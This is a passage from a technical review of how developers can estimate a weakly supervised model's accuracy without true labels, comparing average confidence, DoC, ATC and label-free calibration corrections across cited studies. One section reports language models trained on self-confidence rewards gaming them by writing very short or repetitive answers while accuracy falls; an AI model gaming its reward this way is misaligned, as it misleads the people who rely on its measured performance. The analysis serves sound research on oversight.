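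An example from the section on weak labels shows that the theorem also needs a condition its statement leaves out. A student trained on a calibrated supervisor's soft labels was always right but had a confidence of only 0.58, so its ECE is 0.42, while its supervisor's is zero. With d at about 0.07, the theorem would limit the difference between the two ECEs to 0.26.

The inequality follows if an item's chance of being a true "yes" is the same whether we group items by the student's probabilities or by the supervisor's. A student that has learned more than its supervisor can break this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the inequality for the students developers most want.

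Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on CAI-Harmless, the dataset of preferences about harmlessness from the previous section. They split it at random into three sets of 4,000 examples, one for fine-tuning models on true labels, one for the weak labels and one for testing. They took the supervisors and students from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using four sizes from each. Every model scored both replies in a pair, and the difference between the scores determined its probability that people preferred the first reply.

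More capable students tended to have a larger ECE. When the same student learned from supervisors of increasing size, its ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a large student departs less from a larger supervisor than from a small one, but the larger supervisor may be less well calibrated.

They then trained some students for longer, using the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. Both accuracy and ECE fell towards the supervisor's values. After training on true labels, the smallest Pythia model had a test accuracy of 92.45% and an ECE of 0.049, and the smallest GPT-2 model had a test accuracy of 90.95% and an ECE of 0.042. With enough training, the largest GPT-2 student became less accurate than its supervisor.

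A student can become better calibrated while becoming less accurate, because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy, whether that accuracy is high or low. These supervisors were well calibrated but initially less accurate than their students, and longer training brought the students' calibration and accuracy closer to those of the supervisors.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 91% of items with an average confidence (AC) of 0.91. Early in training, its student might be right on 95% with an AC of 0.87, because it averages the supervisor's conflicting labels. After enough training, the student matches the supervisor's accuracy and AC. Its accuracy has then fallen by 4 points, while its AC has risen by 0.04 and its calibration has improved. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest AC would take the later, less accurate one.

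This example assumes that the early student is underconfident, but the measurements fit an overconfident student equally well, because the ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The measurements also come from an easy task. When a supervisor is 91% accurate, the student's agreement with it can't differ from the student's accuracy by more than 9 points, so AC has less room for error than with a supervisor that is 65% accurate.

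### Image classifiers that adapt without labels

A much larger test of AC comes from test-time adaptation, in which a trained classifier keeps updating on the unlabelled data it receives in use. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) applied six adaptation methods to an image classifier, using photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at the highest severity. The classifier either adapted to each corruption separately or went through all 15 in a row without a reset.

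They estimated accuracy on each batch of 64 images as the classifier's average confidence (AC) after temperature scaling. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column shows the adaptation method for which AC did worst when the corruptions came one after another.

| Data | Classes | AC, separate corruptions | AC, corruptions in a row | Worst method, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
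| CIFAR10-C | 10 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 41.1 (TENT) |
| CIFAR100-C | 100 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 76.6 (EATA) |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 21.9 (SAR) |

Some of the error is sampling noise. If a perfectly calibrated classifier had a confidence of 0.8 on every image, that confidence would still differ from its accuracy on a 64-image batch by about 4 points on average. The 6.4-point error on CIFAR10-C is therefore fairly good, but noise explains little of the errors above 20 points.

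The worst errors occurred when adaptation failed. TENT adjusts the classifier's normalization layers to minimize the entropy of its predictions, which doesn't depend on whether they are right. The classifier can reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every image with complete certainty. With 100 equally common classes, it would then be right 1% of the time and have an AC of 1. Lee and colleagues show a run on CIFAR100-C in which accuracy fell and confidence rose as the predictions concentrated on a few classes.

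Collapse does not account for every large error. On ImageNet-C, AC was off by 17 to 25 points for all six methods in both versions of the experiment. Several methods include safeguards against failure, such as ignoring uncertain images or restoring some of the original weights.

Lee and colleagues didn't test DoC or ATC, but one of their baselines is relevant to both. It uses the adapted classifier's accuracy on held-out labelled images from the original source to estimate its accuracy on the corrupted images. When the classifier collapsed, it failed on the original images too, so the estimate was off by only 1.7 points for EATA and 11.0 for TENT when the CIFAR100-C corruptions were presented one after another. For SAR and CoTTA, which did not collapse, the estimate was off by 38 and 46 points.

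DoC starts from this kind of reference accuracy. A developer who remeasures it after each round of training will see a collapse that also affects the reference items. If the developer instead keeps the old reference accuracy and average confidence and updates only the confidence on new items, DoC's estimate will rise as the model fails. Keeping ATC's old threshold would cause the same problem.

Lee and colleagues propose an estimator that compares the classifier's answers with its answers when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The estimator raises the estimated error when the predictions concentrate on a few classes, which a developer can check without labels. On average, its estimates were off by between 5 and 10 points on each of the three datasets, in both versions of the experiment.

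They also used these estimates to decide when to reset a classifier to its original weights. The resets raised true accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods. Most of the improvement came from the two methods that had failed, TENT and EATA, which gained 37 and 49 points. Three others lost between 5 and 6 points because the resets discarded useful adaptation.

Weakly supervised students have some protection against this kind of collapse, because training on the weak labels still discourages it, even with a confidence loss at α = 0.75. The original confidence loss also splits each batch at its median, so it does not reward a student for giving one answer to everything. On a balanced two-way task, a student that gave only one answer would still be right half the time, so AC could be at most 50 points too high. The entropy penalty from the previous section has no such balancing,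 so it is more like TENT.

### Language models that learn from a better-informed teacher

In on-policy distillation, a language model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each piece of text in them. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as an expert's demonstration or a correct solution. They asked the models to state their confidence as a number after each answer. The table shows average stated confidence (in percent) and how far it exceeded accuracy (in percentage points) before and after training with two such methods, SDFT and SDPO.

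| Model and task | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1 | 88.2 | 94.9 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

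Confidence rose after distillation in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank each time. The paper describes distillation as making overconfidence worse, but a more defensible conclusion is that the models began very overconfident and mostly stayed that way.

Average confidence (AC) would be a poor way to choose between SDFT and SDPO. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence was 97.2% after SDFT and 93.5% after SDPO, but its accuracy was 49.1% after SDFT and 80.6% after SDPO. A developer who relied on stated confidence would choose the model that was 31.5 points less accurate. The paper also reports results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters trained with SDFT. Their average confidence stayed close to 100% at every size, so it gave almost no information about which model was better.

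Confidence this high also causes problems for ATC. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6% before training. This measure counts ties as failures, and ties were probably common because confidence averaged 99.6%. If so, there may be no threshold at which ATC's estimate matches the model's accuracy of 67.6%.

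DoC can't detect a fall in accuracy if confidence hardly changes. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave chemistry questions to the model trained on tool use, its accuracy was 36.7% and its ECE was 0.599. Its average confidence was therefore at most 96.6%, and probably close to that, given how overconfident these models are. With the tool-use items as a reference set, DoC would estimate an accuracy of about 0.676 + (0.966 − 0.996) = 0.646, which is 28 points too high.

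The paper attributes the overconfidence to the teacher having more information than the student. A teacher given a demonstration has good reason for high confidence, and the student learns to express that confidence without the demonstration. But in weak-to-strong training, the supervisor usually has less knowledge than the student, and a calibrated supervisor's soft labels tend to make AC too low. These results are therefore weak evidence that AC will be too high for a weakly supervised student.

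Stated confidence can also differ greatly from the probability a model gives to its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both for five small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. Depending on the model, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability of the chosen answer on the same questions. On four easier datasets, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated.

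For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, the ECE was 0.625 with stated confidence and 0.085 with answer probabilities. But answer probabilities gave Gemma-3-4B an ECE of 0.497. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that changing how they normalized the probabilities shifted the ECE by 0.149 on average. A developer has to compute confidence the same way on the reference set and the new items, or a change of method will appear in the DoC estimate as a change in accuracy.

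### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning with the model's own confidence as the only reward. It measured confidence as self-certainty, which is how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform. On mathematical reasoning, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers.

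*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested self-certainty and four other rewards of this kind and found that the early gains did not last. One of them was majority voting, in which the model answers the same problem several times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then the average share of answers that match the most common one, which is a form of AC with confidence measured by repeated sampling.

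He and colleagues show that training of this kind sharpens the model's initial preferences. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from changing too much in one round. If training found the optimum in each round, the new probability would be

p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by exp(1/β). If the odds double each round, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. A real training step raises the odds by less, but the probability still approaches 1 if the favourite answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right.

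Sharpening can improve accuracy while making AC much worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of the problems. On the other half, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 45%, and its average confidence, measured as the share of its most common answer, is 55%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer, so its accuracy is 50% and its confidence is 100%. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, but AC's error has grown from 10 points to 50.

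In practice, accuracy eventually fell as well. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When the reward came from majority voting, the model at first matched the accuracy of the same model trained with true answers on three test sets. The reward then kept rising while test accuracy declined. They varied the batch size, number of samples and other settings for all five rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

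The five rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined gradually with self-certainty and majority voting. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write very short answers, because each additional piece of text lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. So a language model can raise its confidence by changing how it writes, which a student that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't do.

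To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the entropy rewards. Training changed the model's top answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer.

Runs with 512 or more training problems collapsed, while those with 32 or 128 did not. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give these wrong answers more consistently, but its accuracy on two other sets of problems improved. AC on the training problems would have been close to 1 while accuracy on them was near zero, and it could not have been used to detect the improvement on the other sets. This is a strong reason to compute AC only on items that the student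 did not train on.

In *TTCL*, a different group (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration directly in a related experiment. They trained models without true labels to give an answer and state their confidence in it, and rewarded answers that matched the majority. They compared two targets for the stated confidence. The first was 1 if the answer matched the majority and 0 if it didn't. The second was the share of sampled answers that agreed with the model's answer, based on a slowly updated record of earlier answers to prevent agreement and confidence from reinforcing each other.

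The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, and NQ, a set of factual questions.

| Training | AMC accuracy | AMC ECE | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 0.383 | 8.6% | 0.859 |
| Target: match with the majority | 74.4% | 0.158 | 10.9% | 0.836 |
| Target: share of answers | 77.8% | 0.091 | 10.6% | 0.155 |

Both targets greatly improved calibration on the mathematics problems, where the majority answer was usually right. On the factual questions, treating the majority answer as correct left the model almost as overconfident as before. Using the share of answers as the target worked much better there, probably because the model's answers vary more on questions it can't reliably answer.

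Even with this better target, large calibration errors remained on some tasks. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 3.5% and an ECE of 0.352 after training, so AC could have been as high as 39%. The method assumes that consistent answers are more likely to be right, but a model that has learned a systematic mistake will repeat it consistently.

Unlike weak-to-strong training, these methods use no supervisor. They are closest to a confidence loss with α = 1, where the student's own predictions are its only target. In practice α is lower, and a student's early answers also reflect what it has learned from the weak labels. The collapses that He and colleagues observed therefore suggest a risk with high α and long training, but they do not show that a typical weakly supervised student will collapse.

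### Rewarding correct answers

True labels do not prevent overconfidence either, if they are used only to reward correct answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it for reaching the true answer. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of the ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

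Ma and colleagues used this version because the ordinary ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model's confidence is always 0.98, its ECE falls from 0.58 to 0.18 when its accuracy improves from 40% to 80%, even though its confidence is no more informative. This may partly explain why the gaps shrink after distillation.

They attribute the overconfidence to the form of the reward. A model earns the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. It may then put just as much probability on a wrong response to a similar but unfamiliar problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise found that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and that adding a reward for accurate confidence improves it. Ma and colleagues also tested that method and found that it gave lower accuracy than GRPO.

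This kind of training can also weaken the signal that ATC relies on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its responses and narrowed the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones. A refitted threshold would be affected only if the order of the items also changed, and the averages don't show whether it did.

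Plain weak-to-strong training is less likely to have this problem because it uses cross-entropy, which penalizes unjustified certainty about the labels. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO, which trains directly on preferences, made the model overconfident.

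With weak labels, however, that calibration is to the supervisor's answers rather than to the truth. If a developer then uses the student as a reward model to train another model by reinforcement learning, the new model may learn the student's mistakes and would be rewarded for being certain of them.

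## Checking and correcting the estimates without true labels

A developer without true labels can still compare the student's confidence with the weak labels, the settings of its training loss and the outputs of other models. These comparisons take little effort and can expose a badly distorted estimate. Several published methods also try to correct the distortion. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption, usually that the supervisor's mistakes are random or that some weaker model is calibrated against the true labels.

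### Comparing confidence with the weak labels

The easiest check is to compare AC with the value it should have if the student has learned to predict its supervisor. With hard labels, that value is agreement, G. With soft labels, it is m, the average probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answers. A soft-label student would look underconfident if its AC were compared with G, even if it fitted its labels perfectly. The check should use held-out items, because students copy more of the supervisor's mistakes on items they trained on.

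If the AC nearly matches its expected value after plain training, the student is probably calibrated to its supervisor. The ECE against the weak labels is a stricter test and needs no extra data. An AC well above the expected value suggests sharpening, for example from a confidence loss or overfitting. An AC well below it suggests the student has not finished fitting its labels. On 1,000 items, sampling noise alone can produce a difference of 2 or 3 points.

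A student can match perfectly and still have almost any accuracy. Both ideal students trained on hard labels in the earlier table would pass this check, though one was always right and the other was right 70% of the time.

Following both numbers through training is more informative. Here are four invented checkpoints of a student trained on hard labels:

| Checkpoint | AC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
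| 1 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Up to the third checkpoint, the student gets better at predicting the labels, and its confidence rises at a similar rate. Between the third and fourth, AC rises by 11 points but agreement rises by only one, so nearly all of the extra confidence is sharpening and is not evidence of progress.

The rise in agreement is harder to interpret, because the student could be learning the task or the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right about 70% of the time, the student and supervisor make the same mistake on at least about 13% of all items at the third checkpoint, up from a minimum of 5% at the second. Once agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, each further rise lowers the highest accuracy the student could have, though its actual accuracy may still be improving.

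### Crowded confidences and unbalanced answers

A histogram of the confidences shows whether they still distinguish between items. If most of them are close to 1, they give DoC and ATC little information. Crowding near 1 is normal after training with a confidence loss. Rounding can add to it, which a developer can avoid by storing the difference between the two logits instead of the probability.

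The balance of the student's answers is also worth checking, because it can limit accuracy. If a share π of the items is truly "yes" and the student answers "yes" to a larger share s, at least s − π of the items must be wrong "yes" answers. The same argument applies to "no" answers if s is smaller than π, so accuracy is at most 1 − |s − π|. On a balanced task, a student that answers "yes" 80% of the time is right on at most 70% of items, whatever its confidence. With more classes, the highest possible accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of the smaller of the student's share and the true share.

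This limit requires no assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes, but the developer has to know the true class shares. These shares may be unknown for a new batch, and a change in the student's answers may reflect a change in the items. Balanced answers are also not evidence of accuracy, since a student that gets every item wrong on a balanced task still answers "yes" half the time. The original confidence loss encourages balance, so a student trained with it could pass this check more easily than its accuracy warrants.

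### Undoing the confidence loss

A developer who knows α can recover m as (AC − α)/(1 − α). As the section on the confidence loss explained, m measures only the supervisor's support for the student's answers, not their accuracy. The calculation can still reveal a poor fit. With α = 0.75, for example, an AC of 0.70 would give m = −0.20. An average probability can't be negative, so the student does not fit its training target and the formula doesn't apply.

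The developer can apply the same formula to each item's confidence. This keeps the items in the same order, so ATC's estimate doesn't change once the developer refits the threshold. DoC's estimate does change, because the loss had shrunk the movements in the supervisor's support and the formula restores them.

The restored estimate can be worse. In the previous example with 100 trusted reference items, the student's reference accuracy was 0.80 and its AC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on a new batch, so DoC gave 0.77. After the correction, support falls from 0.68 to 0.56, so DoC gives 0.68. In the version of the example where the student had corrected the supervisor's new mistakes, the true accuracy was 0.80, and the correction increases DoC's error from 3 to 12 points. In the version where the student had got worse, the true accuracy was 0.60, and the correction reduces the error from 17 to 8 points.

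### Correcting for random mistakes

Calibration methods designed for noisy labels aim to match a model's confidence to its accuracy against the true labels. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studied medical image classifiers whose held-out labels contain mistakes. Calibration requires only the accuracy of each group of items with similar confidence, so the method, noisy temperature scaling, doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong.

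Suppose there are k classes, and each true label has a probability ε of being replaced by one of the other k − 1 classes at random. A prediction matches the noisy label if both are right, or if the prediction is wrong and the noise happens to produce the same wrong class. In a group with true accuracy A, the expected share of matches is

G = (1 − ε)·A + (ε / (k − 1))·(1 − A)

Solving this for A gives the group's accuracy. The method then chooses the temperature that brings each group's average confidence closest to its estimated accuracy.

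If the noise favours certain classes, the developer replaces ε with a noise matrix, which gives the probability that each true class turns into each observed class. For each group, the developer tabulates the student's answers against the noisy labels and multiplies that table by the inverse of the noise matrix. The estimated accuracy is the sum of the diagonal entries in the result.

Penso tested noisy temperature scaling by replacing 20% of the labels at random. On one set of chest X-rays, the network's initial calibration error was 4.6%, measured over groups of equal size. Ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels raised it to 11.8%, because the wrong labels made the network look less accurate than it was, so the scaling lowered its confidence too far. Noisy temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.5%, about as low as scaling with clean labels.

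The method also worked fairly well when Penso estimated the noise matrix during training instead of assuming it, except on an unbalanced X-ray dataset in which more than 60% of the images showed no disease. With 5% noise, the calibration error on that dataset was 12.8%, against 5.9% for ordinary scaling on the same noisy labels. Penso knew of no reliable way to estimate the matrix when the classes are unbalanced.

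### What happens when the mistakes are not random

For a two-way task with a supervisor that errs equally often on both classes, ε is 1 − W and the corrected accuracy is

A = (G − (1 − W)) / (2W − 1)

With W = 0.7 and G = 0.64, the estimate is 0.34/0.4 = 0.85. With W = 0.7 and G = 0.8, it is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 1. If the supervisor's mistakes were random, even a perfect student would agree with it only 70% of the time. Agreement of 80% means that the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes, which violates the method's assumption that the student cannot predict them.

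Penso's algorithm limits each group's estimate to the range from 0 to 1, so the developer would see an accuracy of 1 and no sign of a problem, even though the accuracy can be at most 0.9 when W = 0.7 and G = 0.8. The limit is sensible when an estimate overshoots slightly because of sampling noise, but a developer with a weakly supervised student should check the estimates before applying it.

A plausible result doesn't confirm the assumption either. The formula requires the student to be wrong equally often on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. Let b be the student's error rate on the items that the supervisor labelled correctly. Then a little algebra gives the error of the corrected estimate:

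estimate − A = 2W(1 − W)(a0 − b) / (2W − 1)

If W is 0.7, each point by which a0 exceeds b makes the estimate about one point too high. A student that repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes and gets wrong 34% of the items the supervisor got right also has an agreement of 0.64. The formula still gives 0.85, but the student's accuracy is 0.58.

Even models that have never seen a weak label can violate the assumption badly. The averages from Goel and colleagues imply that their supervisors agreed with strong models trained on true labels on 87.1% of items, with both right on 76.3% and both wrong on 10.8%. From this agreement and the supervisors' accuracy, the formula estimates the strong models' accuracy at about 114%. Using the uncorrected agreement as the estimate would have overstated their accuracy by less than a percentage point. An impossible estimate therefore proves that two models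 share mistakes, but not that one copied the other.

The estimates can also be wrong when some items are harder for the supervisor than others. Suppose a student is always right, and its supervisor is right on 85% of the items where the student is confident and 55% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. Using the average W of 0.7, the formula gives 1.375 for the confident half and 0.625 for the other. These average to the correct value of 1, but capping the first at 1 lowers the average to 0.81. The developer would also lower the student's confidence on the harder half, even though the student is always right there.

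### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but overconfident on long messages and underconfident on short ones. Multicalibration requires the model's probabilities to match the actual label frequencies within many such groups at once. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) estimate and correct violations of this requirement without ordinary labelled items.

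One of their settings has a sample of known "yes" items and a sample of unlabelled ones. Suppose that 40% of all items are truly "yes", and that the model gives a probability near 0.8 to 30% of the known "yes" items and 15% of the unlabelled items. Then 15% of all items get that probability, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all items both get it and are truly "yes". The share of "yes" items among those with a probability near 0.8 is therefore 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, so the model is calibrated there, although nobody knows which unlabelled items are "yes". The developer can repeat the calculation for long messages, short messages or any other group. For a finite list of groups, the sampling error of the worst calibration violation grows only slowly with the length of the list.

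Another setting has no labelled items, only two unlabelled batches with different, known proportions of "yes". This resembles weak supervision, because a developer could treat the items the supervisor labelled "yes" as one batch and those it labelled "no" as the other. Futami and Ishida report that estimates from weak data can follow those from true labels, and that corrections based on weak data can improve a model's calibration.

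The calculation requires the true "yes" items in each batch to be a fair sample of all true "yes" items, and likewise for "no". Batches formed from weak labels meet this condition only if the supervisor's mistakes within each class are random. Suppose the classes are balanced and 70% of the first batch and 30% of the second are truly "yes". A student that imitates the supervisor exactly answers "yes" to the whole first batch and to none of the second. Let u be the share of true "yes" items that the student labels "yes", and v the share of true "no" items that it labels "yes". The method would then have to solve

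0.7u + 0.3v = 1

0.3u + 0.7v = 0

The solution is u = 1.75 and v = −0.75, which would mean that the student correctly labels 175% of the true "yes" items. Noisy temperature scaling fails in the same way, giving an accuracy of 1.75 for this student. Checking more groups can't repair the assumption, which may fail in some groups even where the overall figures look possible. The method also depends on the class proportions, which Futami and Ishida take as known or estimated beforehand, and it covers only two-way tasks.

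### Agreement among three models

A developer who doesn't know W could try to infer every model's accuracy from how often the models agree. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, do this for nine small language models and use the estimates to weight the models' votes. The weighted vote was right on 76.9% of 1,560 questions, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model. Weights fitted with true labels gave no statistically significant advantage.

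For a two-way task, three models are enough if each is better than chance and their mistakes are independent of one another and of the class. Write A1 for the student's accuracy and G12 for the agreement between models 1 and 2. Independence implies that 2·G12 − 1 = (2·A1 − 1)(2·A2 − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(2·A1 − 1)² = (2·G12 − 1)(2·G13 − 1) / (2·G23 − 1)

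Suppose the student is right 85% of the time, its supervisor 70% and a third model 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the student agrees with the supervisor on 64% of items and with the third model on 71%, and the supervisor and third model agree on 62%. From these agreement rates, the formula correctly gives 0.85 for the student. If the student instead copies enough of the supervisor's mistakes to raise their agreement to 80%, while its own accuracy stays at 85%, the formula overestimates both accuracies, giving 1.01 for the student and 0.79 for the supervisor.

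Leaving out the supervisor and using two unrelated models would remove the copying. But the estimates would still depend on the models not sharing mistakes for other reasons, and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes. Rozza and colleagues also caution that their estimates may not equal the models' true accuracies.

### Using a calibrated but weaker model

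Another kind of correction works even when the models make the same mistakes, but it requires one of them to be calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a strong but poorly calibrated model, the primary, and a weaker but calibrated one, the reference. They call the two mutually calibrated if some assignment of true answers would make both calibrated at once. If no such assignment exists, they can use the reference to improve the primary.

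Their example concerns an investment that may double in value. The primary gives this a probability of 10% on half the occasions and 70% on the other half, an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50%. The two models can't both be calibrated, since the investment can't double both 40% and 50% of the time. An outsider could profit by making a bet against each model that is slightly favourable to the model according to its own probabilities. The outsider can arrange the bets to gain about 0.4 on the first half of the occasions and lose about 0.2 on the second, whether or not the investment doubles, for an average profit of nearly 0.1.

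The correction replaces the primary's current probabilities with the closest set that doesn't contradict the reference. Kong and colleagues call this a projection. In the example, the two probabilities have to average 50%. If distance is measured by squared error, the closest pair is 20% and 80%.

They prove that if the reference is calibrated, the projection reduces the primary's loss by at least the distance it moves the primary, whatever the true answers are. Here the squared error, summed over both outcomes, falls by 0.02. They also prove that an improvement can be guaranteed only when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

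The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy estimates. Suppose the primary answers "no" with confidence 0.9 on the first half of the occasions and "yes" with confidence 0.7 on the second. Its average confidence is 0.8. The correction changes both confidences to 0.8, so the average stays the same. The reference requires only that the investment doubles half the time overall. The investment could double on every occasion in the second half and none in the first, which would make the primary's accuracy 100%, or the reverse, which would make it zero.

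Kong and colleagues also define the smallest total calibration error the two models could have, which requires no assumption about which model is calibrated. In the example it is 10 points. A large value means that at least one model is miscalibrated, but doesn't show how much of the error belongs to each.

### The supervisor as the reference

Using the weak supervisor as the reference is difficult because successful training removes the contradictions on which the correction depends. The supervisor may still look like a natural choice, since the theorem allows the reference to be a model that trained the student, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

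Suppose the student fits its soft labels, so that across the inputs where it gives "yes" a certain probability, the supervisor's probabilities average to the same value. If each true answer were drawn at random with the probability the supervisor gives it, both the supervisor and the student would be calibrated. The two are therefore mutually calibrated, and no correction based on their outputs can guarantee an improvement. This applies even to the earlier student that was always right with a confidence of 0.58. Its supervisor was calibrated, but the student's underconfidence could not be detected from their outputs.

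A confidence loss can bring contradictions back. In an earlier example, the supervisor gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on every item and was right on 80% of them, and the student agreed with it on 75% of items. At α = 0.75, an ideal student's confidence is 0.95 when it agrees and 0.80 when it disagrees. If the student were calibrated, the supervisor would be right on 95% of the items where they agree and 20% of the rest, or about 76% overall, which contradicts its actual accuracy of 80%.

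If the classes are balanced and the supervisor treats them alike, the projection changes the student's confidences to about 0.99 and 0.76. This is certain to reduce their squared error, but it also raises AC from 0.91 to 0.93. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95, and if it is 0.80, the correction makes AC a worse estimate of it.

Both examples assume a calibrated supervisor. If the reference is miscalibrated, Kong and colleagues show that the improvement is at least D − B√ε, where D is the distance moved, B measures how sharply the loss changes over that distance, and ε is the reference's average calibration error, summed over the classes. In the investment example, D is 0.02 and B is about 0.28, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the true rate is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. This bound is conservative, since direct calculation shows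 that the correction helps whenever the investment doubles more than 45% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, however, the correction increases the squared error by 0.02.

The method can also completely miss a supervisor's overconfidence. If the supervisor gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but is right on only 70% of them, a student that imitates it exactly will do the same. Their outputs don't conflict, so the method changes nothing and both remain overconfident by 20 percentage points.

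### The model from before fine-tuning

The student's own pretrained version, which has never seen the weak labels, is another possible reference. Pretrained language models are often better calibrated than the chat models made from them. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this to fit a temperature without labels, choosing the one that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

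The method fits the temperature only on items where both models give the same answer, because on the others the pretrained model's confidence refers to a different answer. If the pretrained model is perfectly calibrated and right 65% of the time, its average confidence (AC) is 0.65. A tuned model that matches this confidence but is right 71% of the time has an AC 6 points below its accuracy. Disagreements can also push the temperature up without limit. With two classes, every disagreement does so, because the pretrained model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below 0.5, and no temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence in that answer below 0.5.

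The method reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for temperature scaling with true labels. The reference can also be a different model. Using the pretrained Gemma as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. But the method sets the temperature using only items where the models agree, and fine-tuning may have its greatest effects where they disagree. *DiCal* (2026) improves on the method by also correcting for changes in how the tuned model arrives at its answer. It reduced the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter model from 11.3% to 9.2%, compared with 11.0% for the method of Luo and colleagues.

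*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the tuned model's answer to the pretrained model and uses the average probability the pretrained model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. To save computation, a second version trains a linear map from the tuned model's internal state to the pretrained model's, so that the pretrained model doesn't have to process every answer. On average, the two versions reduced the ECE by 43% and 35%, respectively, compared with the best earlier methods that use no labels.

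Large errors remained on some datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full version lowered the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 on one set of trivia questions, but only from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. An AC computed from these confidences could still be 30 points too high on SQuAD.

Kong and colleagues tested their projection on the same kind of problem, with pretrained models of about 8 billion parameters as references for their chat versions. The projection reduced the ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and on CommonsenseQA. "Average" is the plain average of the two models' confidences, and the method in the last column uses true labels.

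| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Kong and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Average | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
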